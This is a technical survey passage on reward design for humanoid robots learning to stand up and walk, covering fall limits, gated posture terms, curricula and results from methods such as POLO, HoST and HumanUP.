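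To fix this, POLO adds an estimate of the reward still to come after the last planned step. Six small neural networks learn this estimate, called a *value function*, from the humanoid's experience. When the networks disagree, mostly in situations the humanoid has rarely visited, POLO gives more weight to the higher estimates, which steers the planner towards postures it hasn't tried.

With this addition, the humanoid learned to stand up consistently after 12,000 steps, or 96 seconds of simulated experience. Lowrey and colleagues say an earlier method, which learned without a model of the physics, needed about five days of experience for tasks such as getting up. The comparison favours POLO because its planner had a perfect copy of the simulator and could test each move before making it.

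With the height reward unchanged, better search was enough to get the humanoid from sitting to standing, so it had been sitting because its learning had stalled. In a further test, the planner used only the value function's prediction for the state 64 steps ahead, without the height reward, and the humanoid still raised itself from the floor. The value function had evidently learned that some low postures are worth passing through, which cannot be seen from the height reward alone.

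### A posture term that waits for height

In *Learning to Get Up*, Tao, Gou and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated character to get up from any fall without imitating recorded human movement. The character is about 1.5 m tall, weighs 38 kg and has 21 controllable joints. Each episode starts by dropping it in a random pose from 1.5 m. It falls almost limp for two seconds, then the policy takes over and chooses new torques 40 times a second.

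The reward multiplies four factors, each made with the Control Suite's tolerance function:

| Factor | Quantity | Full pay | Fall-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | Height of the head | 1.55 m or more | 0.1 at 1.18 m |
| Torso | Cosine of torso tilt, only when the centre of mass is above 0.5 m | 0.9 or more | 0 when upside down |
| Stillness | Horizontal velocity, averaged over two directions | Up to 0.3 m/s | 0.1 at 1.5 m/s |
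| Feet | Horizontal distance between the feet | Up to 0.9 m | 0 at 1.28 m |

Two of these factors rule out unwanted ways of being tall. The stillness factor stops the character from earning the reward while it walks or runs, but still allows a slow roll. Tao and colleagues added the feet factor because getting up with the legs spread wide looked unnatural, and neither head height nor torso angle measures how far apart the legs are.

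The torso factor falls as the torso leans, but only when the centre of mass is above 0.5 m. Below that height, it stays at 1. Without this height condition, a character on its hands and knees would get a torso factor of about 0.53, if the factor falls linearly as it does in the Control Suite. A character sitting upright on the floor with its head at the same height would get 1. The reward would then favour sitting, although hands and knees may be a much better position to rise from. The condition lets the character roll, curl up and lean forward below 0.5 m without lowering its torso factor.

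Gating matters even more when a designer adds reward terms together. If an upright torso adds 0.5 to the reward and full height adds another 0.5, a robot gets the full posture reward as soon as it sits up, and risks losing it by leaning forward to stand. With a gate, the robot gets the posture reward only after it has risen, so that reward can no longer discourage it from standing up.

Crossing the gate in Tao and colleagues' reward can lower the total reward. If the torso is horizontal when the centre of mass passes 0.5 m, the torso factor drops from 1 to 0.53 and nearly halves the total. The head factor quickly makes up for this, and with the head at 0.8 m, a further rise of 2.6 cm is enough. But if the height reward were flatter, the best choice might be to keep the centre of mass just below 0.5 m and avoid the posture penalty. A gated bonus, like the sharper posture term in *PhoneBot*,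 doesn't have this problem because crossing the threshold can only add reward.

The gate also doesn't distinguish kneeling from standing. A character that kneels with a straight back gets the full torso factor whether it is above or below the line, and only the head factor separates kneeling from standing. The gate checks only that the body is high enough, so a character that flings itself into the air passes as easily as one that rises under control.

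### Why the character stopped at kneeling

Tao and colleagues found that training easily got stuck in variants of kneeling. The reward formula suggests that learning had stalled. If a kneeling character's head is at 1.1 m, its head factor is 0.03, compared with 0.96 for a standing character whose head is at 1.5 m. At the discount factor of 0.97 that Tao and colleagues used, standing would be the better policy even if the character received no reward while rising, as long as rising took no more than 110 steps, or 2.75 seconds.

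With the earlier rewards of 0.6, 0.2 and 1, the same discount factor would allow only 22 steps, or about half a second. The difference comes from the shape of the height term. A reward that rises linearly with height is already large for half-way postures, so a slow ascent may not be worth it. The bell-shaped term gives very little reward for those postures, so standing remains the best strategy, but like the Control Suite's standing reward, it gives a character on the floor almost no guidance.

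This probably explains why strength mattered so much in their experiments. They set the character's torque limits from published figures for humans, scaled to the weight of its body parts, with 120 newton-metres for bending the hip and 80 for the knee. The character learned to get up with these limits, but training usually failed when they were fixed at 60%, 50% or 40% of that strength. A strong character reaches more positions through random movement, so it is more likely to find one where the reward is noticeable.

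### Learning strong, then getting weaker

Natural human movement uses much less than maximum strength, so Tao and colleagues wanted to end up with a weaker character. They began at full strength and tested the policy every 20,000 steps from ten fixed starting positions. Whenever the lowest return passed 60, out of at most 250, they reduced the torque limits by 5%. A test that decides when training moves on to a harder level is called a *promotion test*. Because this one used the lowest return, a policy that got up from nine positions but failed from the tenth couldn't pass. A character that knelt for all 250 steps at 0.03 per step would score only about 8, well below the 60 needed to pass.

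Tao and colleagues stopped reducing the character's strength when a level took more than 1.5 times as many steps as the previous one. They kept this cutoff between 300,000 and 800,000 steps. The policy also received the current strength as an input. The strength limits varied slightly from episode to episode, which kept each reduction from being abrupt.

Over ten runs, the final torque limits averaged less than 60% of their initial values. Many characters could therefore get up at 60% if they had first learned at full strength, while characters that started at 60% mostly failed. Both groups had the same body and reward and differed only in what they had learned before, which is strong evidence that learning had stalled in the second group.

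Different runs produced different ways of getting up. Under most policies, the humanoid usually got up from the same side, either its front or its back, and rolled onto that side first if it had landed on the other. Tao and colleagues judged movements with final limits of 40% to 60% more natural than those with final limits above 70%, but describe this as a subjective observation.

### What the reward could not fix

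When Tao and colleagues left out the reduction in strength, the character stood up with abrupt and violent movements. These movements satisfied all four factors, because none measures force or limb speed.

The obvious remedy is to add a penalty to the reward, and the researchers tried several. A penalty on energy had hardly any effect without the gradual weakening. A penalty on joint speed either had no noticeable effect when it was small or made training unstable when it was large. Phasing the penalties in gradually didn't clearly help either. A penalized motion can still increase the total reward if standing earns enough, whereas the character can't exceed a torque limit however much reward that would earn.

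Even the weak character got up faster than most people do, so in a last stage Tao and colleagues recorded its movement, stretched it to between 1.25 and 5 times its original duration, and trained a new policy to follow the slower version. The policy earned reward for matching the recording's centre-of-mass height, torso direction and hip speed. The reward still depended mainly on height and posture, but both now had target values for every moment, and the policy lost as much reward for being too high as for being too low.

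The new policy could pause in many positions and then continue, though it was less stable near the end of the movement. Pausing is a hard test for a motion first learned from a reward for height, because a character that relies on momentum falls over when it stops. When Tao and colleagues skipped the weakening stage and slowed the strong character's movements directly, the resulting policy failed to get up at low speeds.

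The same procedure worked for a character with one arm missing and for one with a knee and an elbow locked straight. All of these characters were simulated. *Learning Humanoid Standing-up Control across Diverse Postures* criticises earlier simulated work on getting up for overlooking the limits of real hardware.

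## Walking humanoids whose torso height serves as a fall limit

Tao and colleagues rewarded their character for raising its head, but in walking tasks, where the robot starts on its feet, designers more often use height as a boundary. The episode ends if the torso drops below a set height, called the *fall limit*, and the robot earns no extra reward for being higher. The limit makes walking easier to learn but barely constrains how the robot moves. When one team removed it, their humanoid learned to slide along on its hips.

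### The rules of the Humanoid task

In Farama Foundation's *Humanoid*, a simulated body with 17 motors has to move forward as fast as possible without falling. In version 4 the centre of the torso starts 1.4 m above the ground, and the episode ends if it leaves the range from 1.0 to 2.0 m. Otherwise the episode lasts 1,000 steps of 0.015 seconds, or 15 seconds in all. The reward at each step is

reward = 5 + 1.25v − control cost − impact cost,

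where v is the forward velocity of the centre of mass in metres per second. The two costs work as they do in Humanoid Standup.

The fixed 5 points are the *survival bonus*, which the robot receives at every step until it falls. This bonus equals the reward for running at 4 m/s. Before penalties, a humanoid that stands still for the whole episode collects 5,000 points, which is 80% of the 6,250 collected by one that walks at 1 m/s.

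### Why ending the episode early helps

Suppose a robot walks well for ten seconds, falls, and thrashes on the ground for the last five seconds of the episode. Dharna and colleagues explain that the penalties for thrashing then count against the good steps before the fall. The thrashing is also close to random, which makes good steps harder to tell from bad ones. Ending the episode at the fall removes this noise.

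Like POLO, many algorithms learn an estimate of the reward still to come. Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020), in *Learning to Locomote*, give the value that this estimate should match as

target = r + γcQ,

where r is the reward at this step, Q is the estimated value of what follows, and c is 0 if the robot has fallen and 1 otherwise. A fall therefore replaces all future reward with zero. With γ = 0.99, a future of 5 points per step is worth 5/(1 − 0.99) = 500 points, and the robot loses nearly all of that by falling. Running out of time shouldn't have the same effect. When Reda and colleagues kept c at 1 for episodes that reached the time limit, learning improved significantly, especially for bodies that often last that long.

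Ending episodes early also saves simulation time. A fall limit gives a beginner that falls after one second about fifteen attempts at walking in 15 simulated seconds, instead of one. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP*, add that the algorithm has fewer policies to search because it doesn't have to learn what to do after a fall. For simple deterministic problems with S states, of which B are out of bounds, they prove that a learner's worst-case loss of reward is at least S/(S − B + 1) times as large without early ending. If 90 of 100 states are out of bounds, the factor is about 9. A humanoid has infinitely many states, so the theorem doesn't apply directly.

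A fall limit based on torso height restricts training to a small part of what the robot's body can do, which Sun and colleagues regard as the main difficulty for existing algorithms. A humanoid trained only with this limit never practises getting up.

The reward includes a survival bonus because a fall also cuts off future penalties. A humanoid that runs every motor at its limit loses 0.27 points per step, or 270 over a full episode. If it can't walk yet and receives no bonus, it can avoid most of that loss by falling at once. *HuMBLE* (2026), which describes a method for using human motion to teach robots to move, still uses a constant survival reward to discourage early endings and keep the total reward positive.

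### Too little bonus and too much

Reda and colleagues trained a simulated two-legged walker ten times with each of three survival bonuses (0, 1 and 5), then compared the policies on the reward excluding that bonus. A bonus of 1 worked best by a clear margin. Without a bonus, the walker had trouble discovering a basic gait and ended up falling forward, while too large a bonus led it to balance without ever taking a step.

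The Humanoid formula can show how both happen, although their walker had a different reward. The velocity term gives 1.25/0.015 = 83 points for every metre, however the robot covers it. If a humanoid topples forward and its centre of mass travels 0.7 m before the torso reaches the limit, it gains 58 points. Without a survival bonus, standing gains nothing, so a robot early in training scores higher by toppling, much as Sims's towers did. With a bonus of 5 points per timestep, staying upright for twelve more timesteps adds 60 points, which is more than the fall gives.

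A large bonus has the opposite effect because walking is risky. Let b be the bonus and p the chance that a walking humanoid falls at any given step. Ignoring the costs and the time limit, walking has an expected return of (b + 1.25v)/(1 − γ + γp), and standing still has b/(1 − γ). Walking is better when

p < (1 − γ)/γ × 1.25v/b.

At 1 m/s, with γ = 0.99 and a bonus of 5, walking earns more than standing still only if the humanoid falls less than once in about 400 timesteps, or six seconds. With a bonus of 1, the limit is once in about 80 timesteps, or 1.2 seconds. A humanoid early in training is much more likely to meet the second condition, so the smaller bonus encourages it to keep walking while it is still clumsy.

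A humanoid earns the same bonus for staying upright whether it walks or stands still, but walking also earns a reward for speed. A robot that only stands has therefore stalled in training, unless the penalty for the effort of walking outweighs the speed reward. Reda and colleagues saw this stalling more often when the policy chose target joint angles instead of torques, because a constant set of angles is enough to hold a standing posture. They avoided it by starting the early training episodes from a wider range of postures.

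### The humanoid that slid on its hips

In *Proximal Policy Gradient Arborescence for Quality Diversity Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Batra, Fontaine and colleagues wanted a collection of different gaits instead of a single best one. They divided the possible gaits into a grid according to the fraction of the episode each foot spent on the ground. For each cell, their algorithm, PPGA, looks for the policy with the highest reward. The reward favours forward progress and stability and penalises energy use. One policy it found moves by jumping, with the left foot on the ground 30% of the time and the right foot 22%.

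PPGA looks for new patterns of foot contact, and among policies with the same pattern it favours the one with the higher reward. Dharna and colleagues say that it is based on novelty search, a method that rewards a learner for doing something it has never done before, but this describes only the search for new patterns.

Batra and colleagues told Dharna and colleagues that they removed the fall limit because they were curious about what PPGA would find without it. They had assumed that zero foot contact was impossible, because a foot has to touch the ground sometimes. Without the limit, the humanoid fell over immediately and learned to push itself forward with its hips, almost gliding, while holding its torso and hands in the air. Both feet had close to zero contact with the ground.

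A fall limit quickly ends the episode if a humanoid lifts its feet. With the Farama Foundation's numbers, its torso drops from 1.4 m to the 1.0 m limit in less than 0.3 seconds.

The slide isn't obviously a failure. The cell for zero contact is for the best way to move forward with both feet off the ground, and sliding on the hips is a reasonable answer. It fails only against the unstated expectation that a humanoid should walk. It's also unclear whether sliding beats walking, since the account gives no speed or reward for the slide, and PPGA keeps the best policy in each cell even if policies in other cells score far higher.

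Dharna and colleagues compare the slide with a result from a six-legged robot that Cully and colleagues described in 2015. Cully's team wanted the robot to keep walking after damage, so they first searched in simulation for the fastest gait for every combination of times its six feet could spend on the ground. A robot with a broken leg could then try gaits that relied on its other legs. The team thought the robot couldn't move with all six feet off the ground, but the search found a gait in which it flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

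Both searches measured contact only at the feet, so the robots could use their hips and elbows to move. Walking on elbows might be useful for a robot with damaged feet.

### What the limit leaves open

Sun and colleagues call a limit *loose* if the best policy would stay within it anyway, and *tight* if it excludes the policy that would otherwise score highest. They count the height limits in walking tasks as loose, which may well be true of the ordinary Humanoid reward if a good runner is faster than any policy that slides. However, the limit was tight for the zero-contact cell in PPGA's grid.

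A designer could check whether a height limit changes which behavior earns the most reward by removing the limit and training again. If the robot still walks, the limit probably only made training easier. If it slides or crawls, the designer would still have to compare its reward with that of a good walk, because training is harder without a limit and may have stalled.

The Humanoid reward has no term for feet, gait or the angle of the torso. If a humanoid on the floor kept receiving the survival bonus, it would earn as much by sliding as by walking at the same speed, apart from any difference in penalties. This flaw doesn't show because the fall limit ends the episode before the robot can slide. But the limit doesn't favor walking over other ways of moving that keep the torso above 1.0 m.

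A robot in a deep crouch, with its torso at 1.01 m, earns the same 5 points as one with its torso at 1.4 m. Crouching takes effort, but the penalty for running every motor at its limit is only as large as the reward for an extra 0.22 m/s. A crouched gait that is faster than an upright one by more than that scores higher however hard the motors work, as long as the robot doesn't hit the ground harder.

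A humanoid can also lean far forward without crossing the fall limit. If its body tilts rigidly about its feet by an angle θ, its torso height is 1.4 × cos θ, which stays above the 1.0 m limit up to a tilt of 44°. It would topple if it held such a lean, but it can lunge into it repeatedly and catch itself each time.

Raising the limit to 1.3 m would exclude the deep crouch and cut the allowed lean to 22°. It would also end episodes when the robot has only stumbled, so the policy would train less on recovering balance. A posture term or a separate tilt limit addresses leaning more directly.

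### Pelvis height in the "Learning to Run" challenge

The 2017 "Learning to Run" contest used the pelvis both for the score and for the fall limit. Kidziński, Mohanty and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Run challenge*, describe how they asked entrants to control a simulated skeleton with 18 leg muscles on a course with soft balls as obstacles. The skeleton could move only forwards, backwards, up and down. An episode ended after 10 seconds or when the pelvis fell below 0.65 m, and the score was

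X − λ∫√L dt,

where X is the distance in metres that the pelvis had travelled and L is the sum of the squared forces in the ligaments. The second term was meant to discourage movements that would injure a person. By mistake, the organisers set λ to only 10⁻⁷. At that setting, a combined ligament force of 1,000 newtons throughout the run costs one millimetre of distance.

The contest drew 442 teams, and the best score was 45.97. *Learning to Run challenge solutions* (Kidziński, Mohanty and colleagues, 2018) describes the methods of eight of the leading teams. Michalewski, Miłoś and Osiński's first skeletons jumped like kangaroos, with both legs together. The team blamed poor exploration and made the policy hold each action for four steps, which produced their first real walkers. Some of their skeletons still never bent one leg. An extra reward for keeping the knee angle within a certain range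 improved the gait and made training much faster. Pavlov, Kolesnikov and Plis's skeletons used the muscles of only one leg, and the other leg just followed. The team fixed this by adding a mirror image of every recorded movement to the training data.

All of these gaits kept the pelvis above the limit and moved it forward, so they earned reward. But in most cases, learning had stalled. Pavlov's team, for example, reached a best reward of 38.46 with the mirror images and 30.90 without them in otherwise identical training.

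Stelmaszczyk and Jarosik added 0.01 points for every timestep survived, to help the skeleton take its first step, and penalized straight legs and a pelvis ahead of the head. With one of the three algorithms they tried, the skeleton stood still for all 1,000 timesteps and collected about 10 points. With another, they reached 18.63 m in the final stage.

Penalising falls directly had a similar effect when Michalewski's team tried it. The skeleton always lasted the full 10 seconds but moved much more slowly. Huang and Zhou, who came second, reduced falls without changing the reward. At every step, they generated an action from each of ten separately trained policies and chose the one with the highest combined score from ten value estimates. Compared with using a single policy, this cut falls from 25 to 4 in 100 tests and raised the average reward from 32.1 to 39.3.

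The organisers also wanted realistic human movement, but the score measured this only through the ligament penalty, which had very little weight. Kidziński and colleagues ran the better entries on flat ground and compared their joint angles with recordings of 20 people running at 4 m/s. The skeletons pushed off and lifted their legs in roughly the right order, but their hips swung too far in both directions. Their knees were too bent when the foot landed, and bent most at about 80% of the stride instead of 65%.

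The organisers suspect that the hips swung too far because the model couldn't move its legs sideways to clear the ground. They suggest a more detailed body and a reward that accounts for energy use. They also think that probably nobody found the best solution, so a better search might have changed these gaits even with the same scoring.

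## Getting real humanoids up from the floor

The skeletons in the running contest started on their feet, and falling only reduced the distance they covered. A real humanoid that falls must get up by itself or wait for someone to lift it. *Learning Getting-Up Policies for Real-World Humanoid Robots* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports that robots fell in 26 of 46 trials at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a contest for disaster-response robots, and needed human help after 25 of those falls.

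In 2025 two teams trained the Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid that is 1.32 m tall and weighs 35 kg, to get up without help. Both used simulation, with rewards for height and posture. With those rewards the robot learned to get up, but too violently for the real machine, so much of the work in both projects went into slowing its movements without stopping it from learning.

### Why the torso has to go down first

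A robot learning to walk gets feedback on whether it is moving forward within a few tens of simulation steps. He et al. point out that feedback is slower for getting up, because many parts of the body first have to move the wrong way. The torso may need to tilt down for seconds before it tilts up. A robot sitting on the floor has its weight on its hips, and to stand it must move that weight over its feet, which usually means leaning forward and lowering its head.

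A policy that always moved towards more height and a more upright torso would therefore sit up and stay there, as POLO's humanoid did with a short planning horizon. Random variation rarely produces several seconds of coordinated movement that lowers the reward. The robot also has to discover which body parts to push with, and in what order. Walking has a regular left-right pattern of contacts, but getting up may involve the hands, elbows, knees and back.

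Rewarding height at every step also rewards speed. If the robot chooses actions 50 times a second, standing up one second sooner gives it 50 more steps of full reward. A simulated robot doesn't break when it slams an arm into the floor, so it can learn to stand up in ways that could damage a real one.

### The reward in HoST

*Learning Humanoid Standing-up Control across Diverse Postures*, by Huang, Ren and colleagues, presents a method named HoST. It adds up a long list of reward terms in four groups:

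| Group | Weight | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Task | 2.5 | Head height, tilt of the base |
| Style | 1 | Limits on waist, hip, knee and shoulder angles; distance between the feet; upright shins; level ankles |
| Regularisation | 0.1 | Joint speed, acceleration, torque and power; changes from one command to the next |
| Post-task | 1 | Stillness, upright base, base height, arm posture, level feet |

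The base is the body's reference point, roughly the pelvis. Its height also divides the movement into stages: righting the body below 0.45 m, rising between 0.45 m and 0.65 m, and standing above 0.65 m. The post-task terms apply only above 0.65 m, and the style terms for upright shins and slow rotation apply only above 0.45 m.

Both task terms use the tolerance function from the Control Suite. The height term, described earlier, gives full reward at head heights of 1 m or more and has a margin of 1 m. The posture term gives full reward when the cosine of the tilt is at least 0.99, which allows a lean of up to 8°. Its margin is 1, so the reward falls to 0.05 when the cosine is 1 below that threshold. A robot lying flat gets about 0.05 from the posture term, and one leaning 60° gets 0.49.

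On their own, these two terms would make it hard for the robot to learn to stand up from sitting. Suppose the G1 sits upright with its head at 0.7 m and has to lean 60° forward, with its head at 0.45 m, before it can stand. Sitting earns 1.81 out of 2 (0.81 for height and 1 for tilt), while leaning forward earns a total of only 0.99. With HoST's discount factor of 0.99, standing up would be better than staying seated only if it took no more than 20 steps, or 0.4 seconds.

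The post-task terms change this ordering, because they have large weights and a sitting robot gets none of them. In a plain sum of the task and post-task groups, sitting earns 4.5 per step, leaning forward 2.5, and a perfect stand 57.5. The robot could spend 326 steps, or 6.5 seconds, leaning forward before reaching a perfect stand and still earn more than by sitting. The post-task terms may therefore keep the reward's optimum from being in the wrong place, as well as encouraging good posture after the task is over.

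The post-task group also contains a height term, which rewards the robot for keeping its base near a target height. The robot loses 18% of that reward if its base is 10 cm too low or too high. The height term in the task group instead gives full reward for any head height above 1 m, so it doesn't penalize hopping.

### Four critics instead of one

Rewards of such different sizes are hard to learn from together. Like POLO, HoST estimates the reward still to come, using a network called a *critic*. An action's *advantage* is how much better its outcome was than the critic's estimate, and learning makes actions with a positive advantage more likely.

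HoST trains a separate critic for each group. Before it combines the four advantages, it subtracts each group's average over the current batch of experience and divides by the standard deviation:

A = 2.5 A(task) + 1 A(style) + 0.1 A(regularisation) + 1 A(post-task).

After this scaling, a group's influence depends on its weight in the formula, not on the raw size of its rewards. Huang and colleagues tested the same reward terms with a single critic, and the simulated robot never stood up on any terrain. This is strong evidence that learning stalled, because standing up was possible and scored well under the same terms.

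The scaling makes failures harder to diagnose. The standard deviations change during training, so the value of a centimetre of height relative to a smooth movement changes too. Because the policy no longer maximises one fixed sum, comparing the total rewards for kneeling and standing gives only a rough guide.

### An upward pull and a limit on the motors

Separate critics don't help a robot find movements that it never tries. Huang and colleagues found that getting from lying on the ground to stable kneeling was the hardest step to discover through random variation. They therefore had the simulator pull the base upwards with a force of 200 newtons, about 58% of the robot's weight. The pull starts only when the trunk is nearly vertical, so the robot still has to learn to sit up by itself.

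Each time the head reaches a target height at the end of an episode, the pull drops by 20 newtons. Height therefore determines when the pull is reduced, as well as part of the reward. A robot that leaps up early and then collapses doesn't pass, because its height is checked at the end of the episode.

The same test gradually limits how hard the robot can move. At each step the policy gives every joint a target angle, at most β radians from the current one, and the motor pulls towards the target like a spring. The bound β starts at 1 and falls by 0.02 with each promotion until it reaches 0.25. In simulation, the spring at the hip has a stiffness of 150 newton-metres per radian, so the largest torque the policy can command there from a standstill falls from 150 to 37.5 newton-metres. This works much like the shrinking torque limits of Tao and colleagues.

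A third restriction is meant to reduce shaking. Training adds a penalty when the policy's output changes a lot between two consecutive states, and a weaker penalty when the critics' estimates do. This makes the policy less likely to respond to small changes in sensor readings with large changes in its commands.

In simulation the complete method stood up in 99.5% of episodes on flat ground, 99.8% from a platform that supports the trunk, and 94.2% from leaning against a wall. Success meant that the base rose above 0.7 m and stayed there. Taking parts away had very different effects:

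- Without the upward pull, the robot stood up only from the platform, where it doesn't have to get from the floor to its knees. A bonus for visiting unfamiliar states, used in place of the pull, helped only a little.
- Without the bound on the targets, it still learned to stand, but on flat ground the measure of jerky joint movement rose from 2.90 to 9.52.
- With the bound fixed at 0.25 from the start, it stood up from the wall in 84.6% of episodes. Huang and colleagues judged these movements less natural, because the tight bound had restricted exploration.
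- Without the style terms, it stood up in 99.2% of episodes on flat ground, 21.4% on a slope, and never from the wall.

The name "style" is misleading. In the last result, the style terms, which seem to concern appearance, helped the robot find a workable way to rise on the harder terrains.

### Twenty trials on the G1

Huang and colleagues then ran the policy on a real G1, five times from each of four starting positions. They compared it with a policy trained without the penalty on abrupt changes of output:

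| Start | HoST, real robot | Without the penalty, real robot | Without the penalty, simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat ground | 5/5 | 5/5 | 92.3% |
| Platform | 5/5 | 2/5 | 99.8% |
| Wall | 5/5 | 4/5 | 97.8% |
| Slope | 5/5 | 0/5 | 98.8% |
| Total | 20/20 | 11/20 | |

On the slope, the policy without the penalty almost always stood up in simulation but never did in the real world, because it oscillated. The simulated success rate, measured by the height of the base, is itself a proxy for success on the real robot, and it gave no reason to prefer the smoother policy.

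Twenty successes in twenty trials is a good result but a small sample. A policy with a true success rate of 86% would succeed in all twenty trials about 5% of the time. In further tests of three trials each, the robot stood up every time with up to 10 kg of added load and in two of three trials with 12 kg. It also stood up when the experimenters randomly cut 15% of the torque commands, but failed all three times at 20%.

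The real robot was also weaker than the simulated one. The team had to raise the hip stiffness from 150 to 200 and the knee stiffness from 200 to 275 to make up for missing torque. Training from face-up and face-down positions together made the policy worse. Training from face-down positions alone worked, but needed stricter limits on the hip joints to prevent violent movements.

### HumanUP: find the motion first, then make it safe

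HoST tightens its limits while the robot learns. HumanUP, a method from He and colleagues, instead splits training into two stages. In the first, a policy learns any way of getting up, with weak penalties on effort, simplified body shapes and one standard lying position. Some episodes start with the robot already standing. In the second, a new policy learns to follow a slowed-down recording of that motion, with strong penalties, accurate body shapes, uneven ground and random starting positions.

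He and colleagues describe the rewards of the first stage as sparse, but the published height terms pay at every step. The head and the base each earn

5 × (eʰ − 1),

where h is the height in metres. A standing G1 with its head at 1.24 m and its base at 0.7 m earns about 17 from the two terms together. If it sits with its head at 0.7 m and its base at 0.15 m, it earns about 6. Sitting therefore gives roughly a third of the height reward for standing, whereas in the example above it gave 90% of HoST's two task terms.

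The posture term is very small. It is 0.68 when the body is upright and 0.25 when it is horizontal, so tipping forward by itself lowers the reward by at most 0.43. Tipping forward also lowers the head, and a drop from 0.7 to 0.4 m reduces the reward by 2.6. The height term is therefore mainly what discourages the robot from leaning forward. Other terms reward standing on the feet and moving the left and right sides of the body alike, which leaves fewer movements to search through.

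One of the smaller reward terms has an obvious loophole. The robot earns 1 point whenever its base is higher than at the previous step, by any amount, and loses nothing when the base sinks. A standing robot that rose slightly for nine steps and dropped back on the tenth would earn the point 90% of the time. He and colleagues report no such bobbing, and the penalties on movement may have outweighed the points it would earn. The second stage would remove most of it anyway, because that policy is rewarded for following the recording.

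The first stage found a motion that took less than a second, which the team considered unsafe for the robot, so they stretched it to eight seconds. Stretching it to only four seconds led to large torques and joint speeds, and training didn't converge when they stretched it to ten times its original length.

### When a violent rise gets the higher score

He and colleagues tested HumanUP in simulation against a policy trained with the reward and curriculum of *Learning to Get Up*. An attempt counted as successful if the head was at least 1.1 m high at the end. Jitter measures how abruptly the commands change, and energy measures the motors' effort:

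| Policy | Success, face up | Success, face down | Jitter, face up / face down | Energy, face up / face down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tao and colleagues' reward | 92.6% | 99.0% | 5.39 / 11.73 | 650 / 1,015 |
| HumanUP | 95.3% | 92.1% | 0.56 / 0.39 | 92 / 70 |
| HumanUP, first stage only | 24.8% | 27.6% | 13.70 / 5.56 | 1,311 / 1,213 |

When the robot starts face down, the older reward has the higher success rate, but it also produces 30 times the jitter, and the robot stumbles and keeps jumping after it has got up. The reward formula may partly explain this. Its stillness factor measures only horizontal velocity, so hopping on the spot doesn't lower it, and its height factor doesn't penalize a head that is too high. However, Tao and colleagues designed the reward for an animated character, which has no gearboxes that these movements could damage.

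HumanUP's first stage did badly here partly because it trained the robot from only one lying position, while the test used thousands. Training everything in a single stage failed completely, because the strict penalties kept the robot from finding any way to get up.

The team tested the real G1 on six kinds of ground, including concrete, muddy grass, a grassy slope and snow. HumanUP got up from its back in 78.3% of attempts, compared with 41.7% for the manufacturer's own controller, which replays a hand-made sequence. These percentages are consistent with 47 and 25 successes out of 60, or ten attempts on each surface. HumanUP also rolled over from front to back, which the manufacturer's controller cannot do, in 98.3% of attempts. Its learned motion for getting up took about six seconds, compared with nearly eleven for the manufacturer's, and heated the arm motors less because it relied more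 on the stronger legs.

Most of HumanUP's failures happened because the robot slipped on snow or placed a foot badly on the slope. Simulation results again predicted real performance poorly. A version trained throughout with simplified body shapes had a 94% success rate from face-up positions in simulation but failed all five real attempts on flat ground.

The two projects' hardware results don't show which method is better, because the starting positions and surfaces differ. He et al. also acknowledge a gap between HumanUP's reward and its goal. They write that their formulation leaves the desired behaviour under-specified and may lead to *reward hacking*, which means scoring well in a way the designer didn't want. For example, they mention that the robot sometimes raises its hands unnaturally for balance.

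### Adding and multiplying

HoST and HumanUP add their reward terms together, while Tao and colleagues and the Control Suite multiply them. The choice matters most for half-way postures. Take a robot that kneels with an upright torso, and give it scores between 0 and 1 for height, tilt and stillness. To stand, it has to lean forward and move, which lowers two of the scores for a while:

| Posture | Height | Tilt | Stillness | Average | Product |
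|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying still | 0.1 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.005 |
| Kneeling, torso upright | 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Leaning forward to rise | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.06 |
| Standing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When the reward is the average of its three terms, kneeling earns 80% of the reward for standing. With a discount factor of 0.99, standing up is then the better policy only if it takes the robot no more than 40 steps, or 0.8 seconds at 50 steps a second. When the reward is the product of the terms, kneeling earns 40%, and the robot can take up to 101 steps, or about two seconds. A robot that needs 1.5 seconds to rise should therefore stay on its knees under the average but stand up under the product.

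The product is a poor guide while the robot is on the floor, however. If a robot that lies still raises its height score from 0.1 to 0.2, the average goes from 0.38 to 0.42 and the product from 0.005 to 0.01. Although the product doubles, the gain is so small that random variation in the rewards can hide it. The average also discourages getting up, because lying still earns a third of the maximum for stillness alone, and a robot loses part of that when it starts trying to rise.

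Spraggett (2025), in *Learning to Get Up Across Morphologies*, keeps the sum but shrinks the stillness terms. He trained one policy for seven simulated humanoids between 0.48 and 0.81 m tall, with the reward

exp(−10(h − 1)²) + exp(−10θ²), the second term only if h > 0.4,

plus at most 0.1 for slow joints, 0.05 for steady commands and 0.1 for avoiding self-collision. Here θ is the forward or backward tilt in radians, and h is the head's height above the feet. The target of 1 presumably stands for the robot's full height, since none of the robots is a metre tall.

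Because the stillness terms are small, a robot on the floor loses little reward by moving. Spraggett gates the tilt term because it might otherwise impede exploration. Above the gate, a kneeling robot at 70% of its full height receives 0.41 + 1 from the two main terms, against 2 for standing, and a 20° lean reduces its reward by 0.7. Standing up is still worthwhile under this reward because the robots rise quickly. A recorded rise takes two seconds, or 40 of the policy's slow 0.05-second steps, and by the same calculation as before, the robot could lean for about 59 steps and still gain by standing up.

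The shared policy got up in more than 58% of attempts on every robot, and in more than 80% on four of the seven. On NUGUS, the tallest robot, it succeeded in 81% of attempts, 61 percentage points more than policies trained on NUGUS alone, which did not learn to get up reliably. The body and the reward were the same, so the separate policies had stalled, and practice on other bodies supplied the movements they had missed. On robots left out of training, success was mostly between 17% and 42%, though training on a well-chosen set of four robots raised it to 86% on one left-out robot.

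*PhoneBot* combines sums and products in its stand-up reward. It adds terms for height and an upright torso, so a robot on the floor is rewarded for partial progress. Two further terms multiply scores for height, tilt and joint posture, and one of these, the stable-stand bonus, also includes stillness. Keeping the body still therefore earns nothing until the robot is nearly standing. The products increase the difference in reward between standing and almost standing, but most of the reward still comes from the sum. For a perfect stand, the two products supply 0.875 of about 5.9 points, or 15%.

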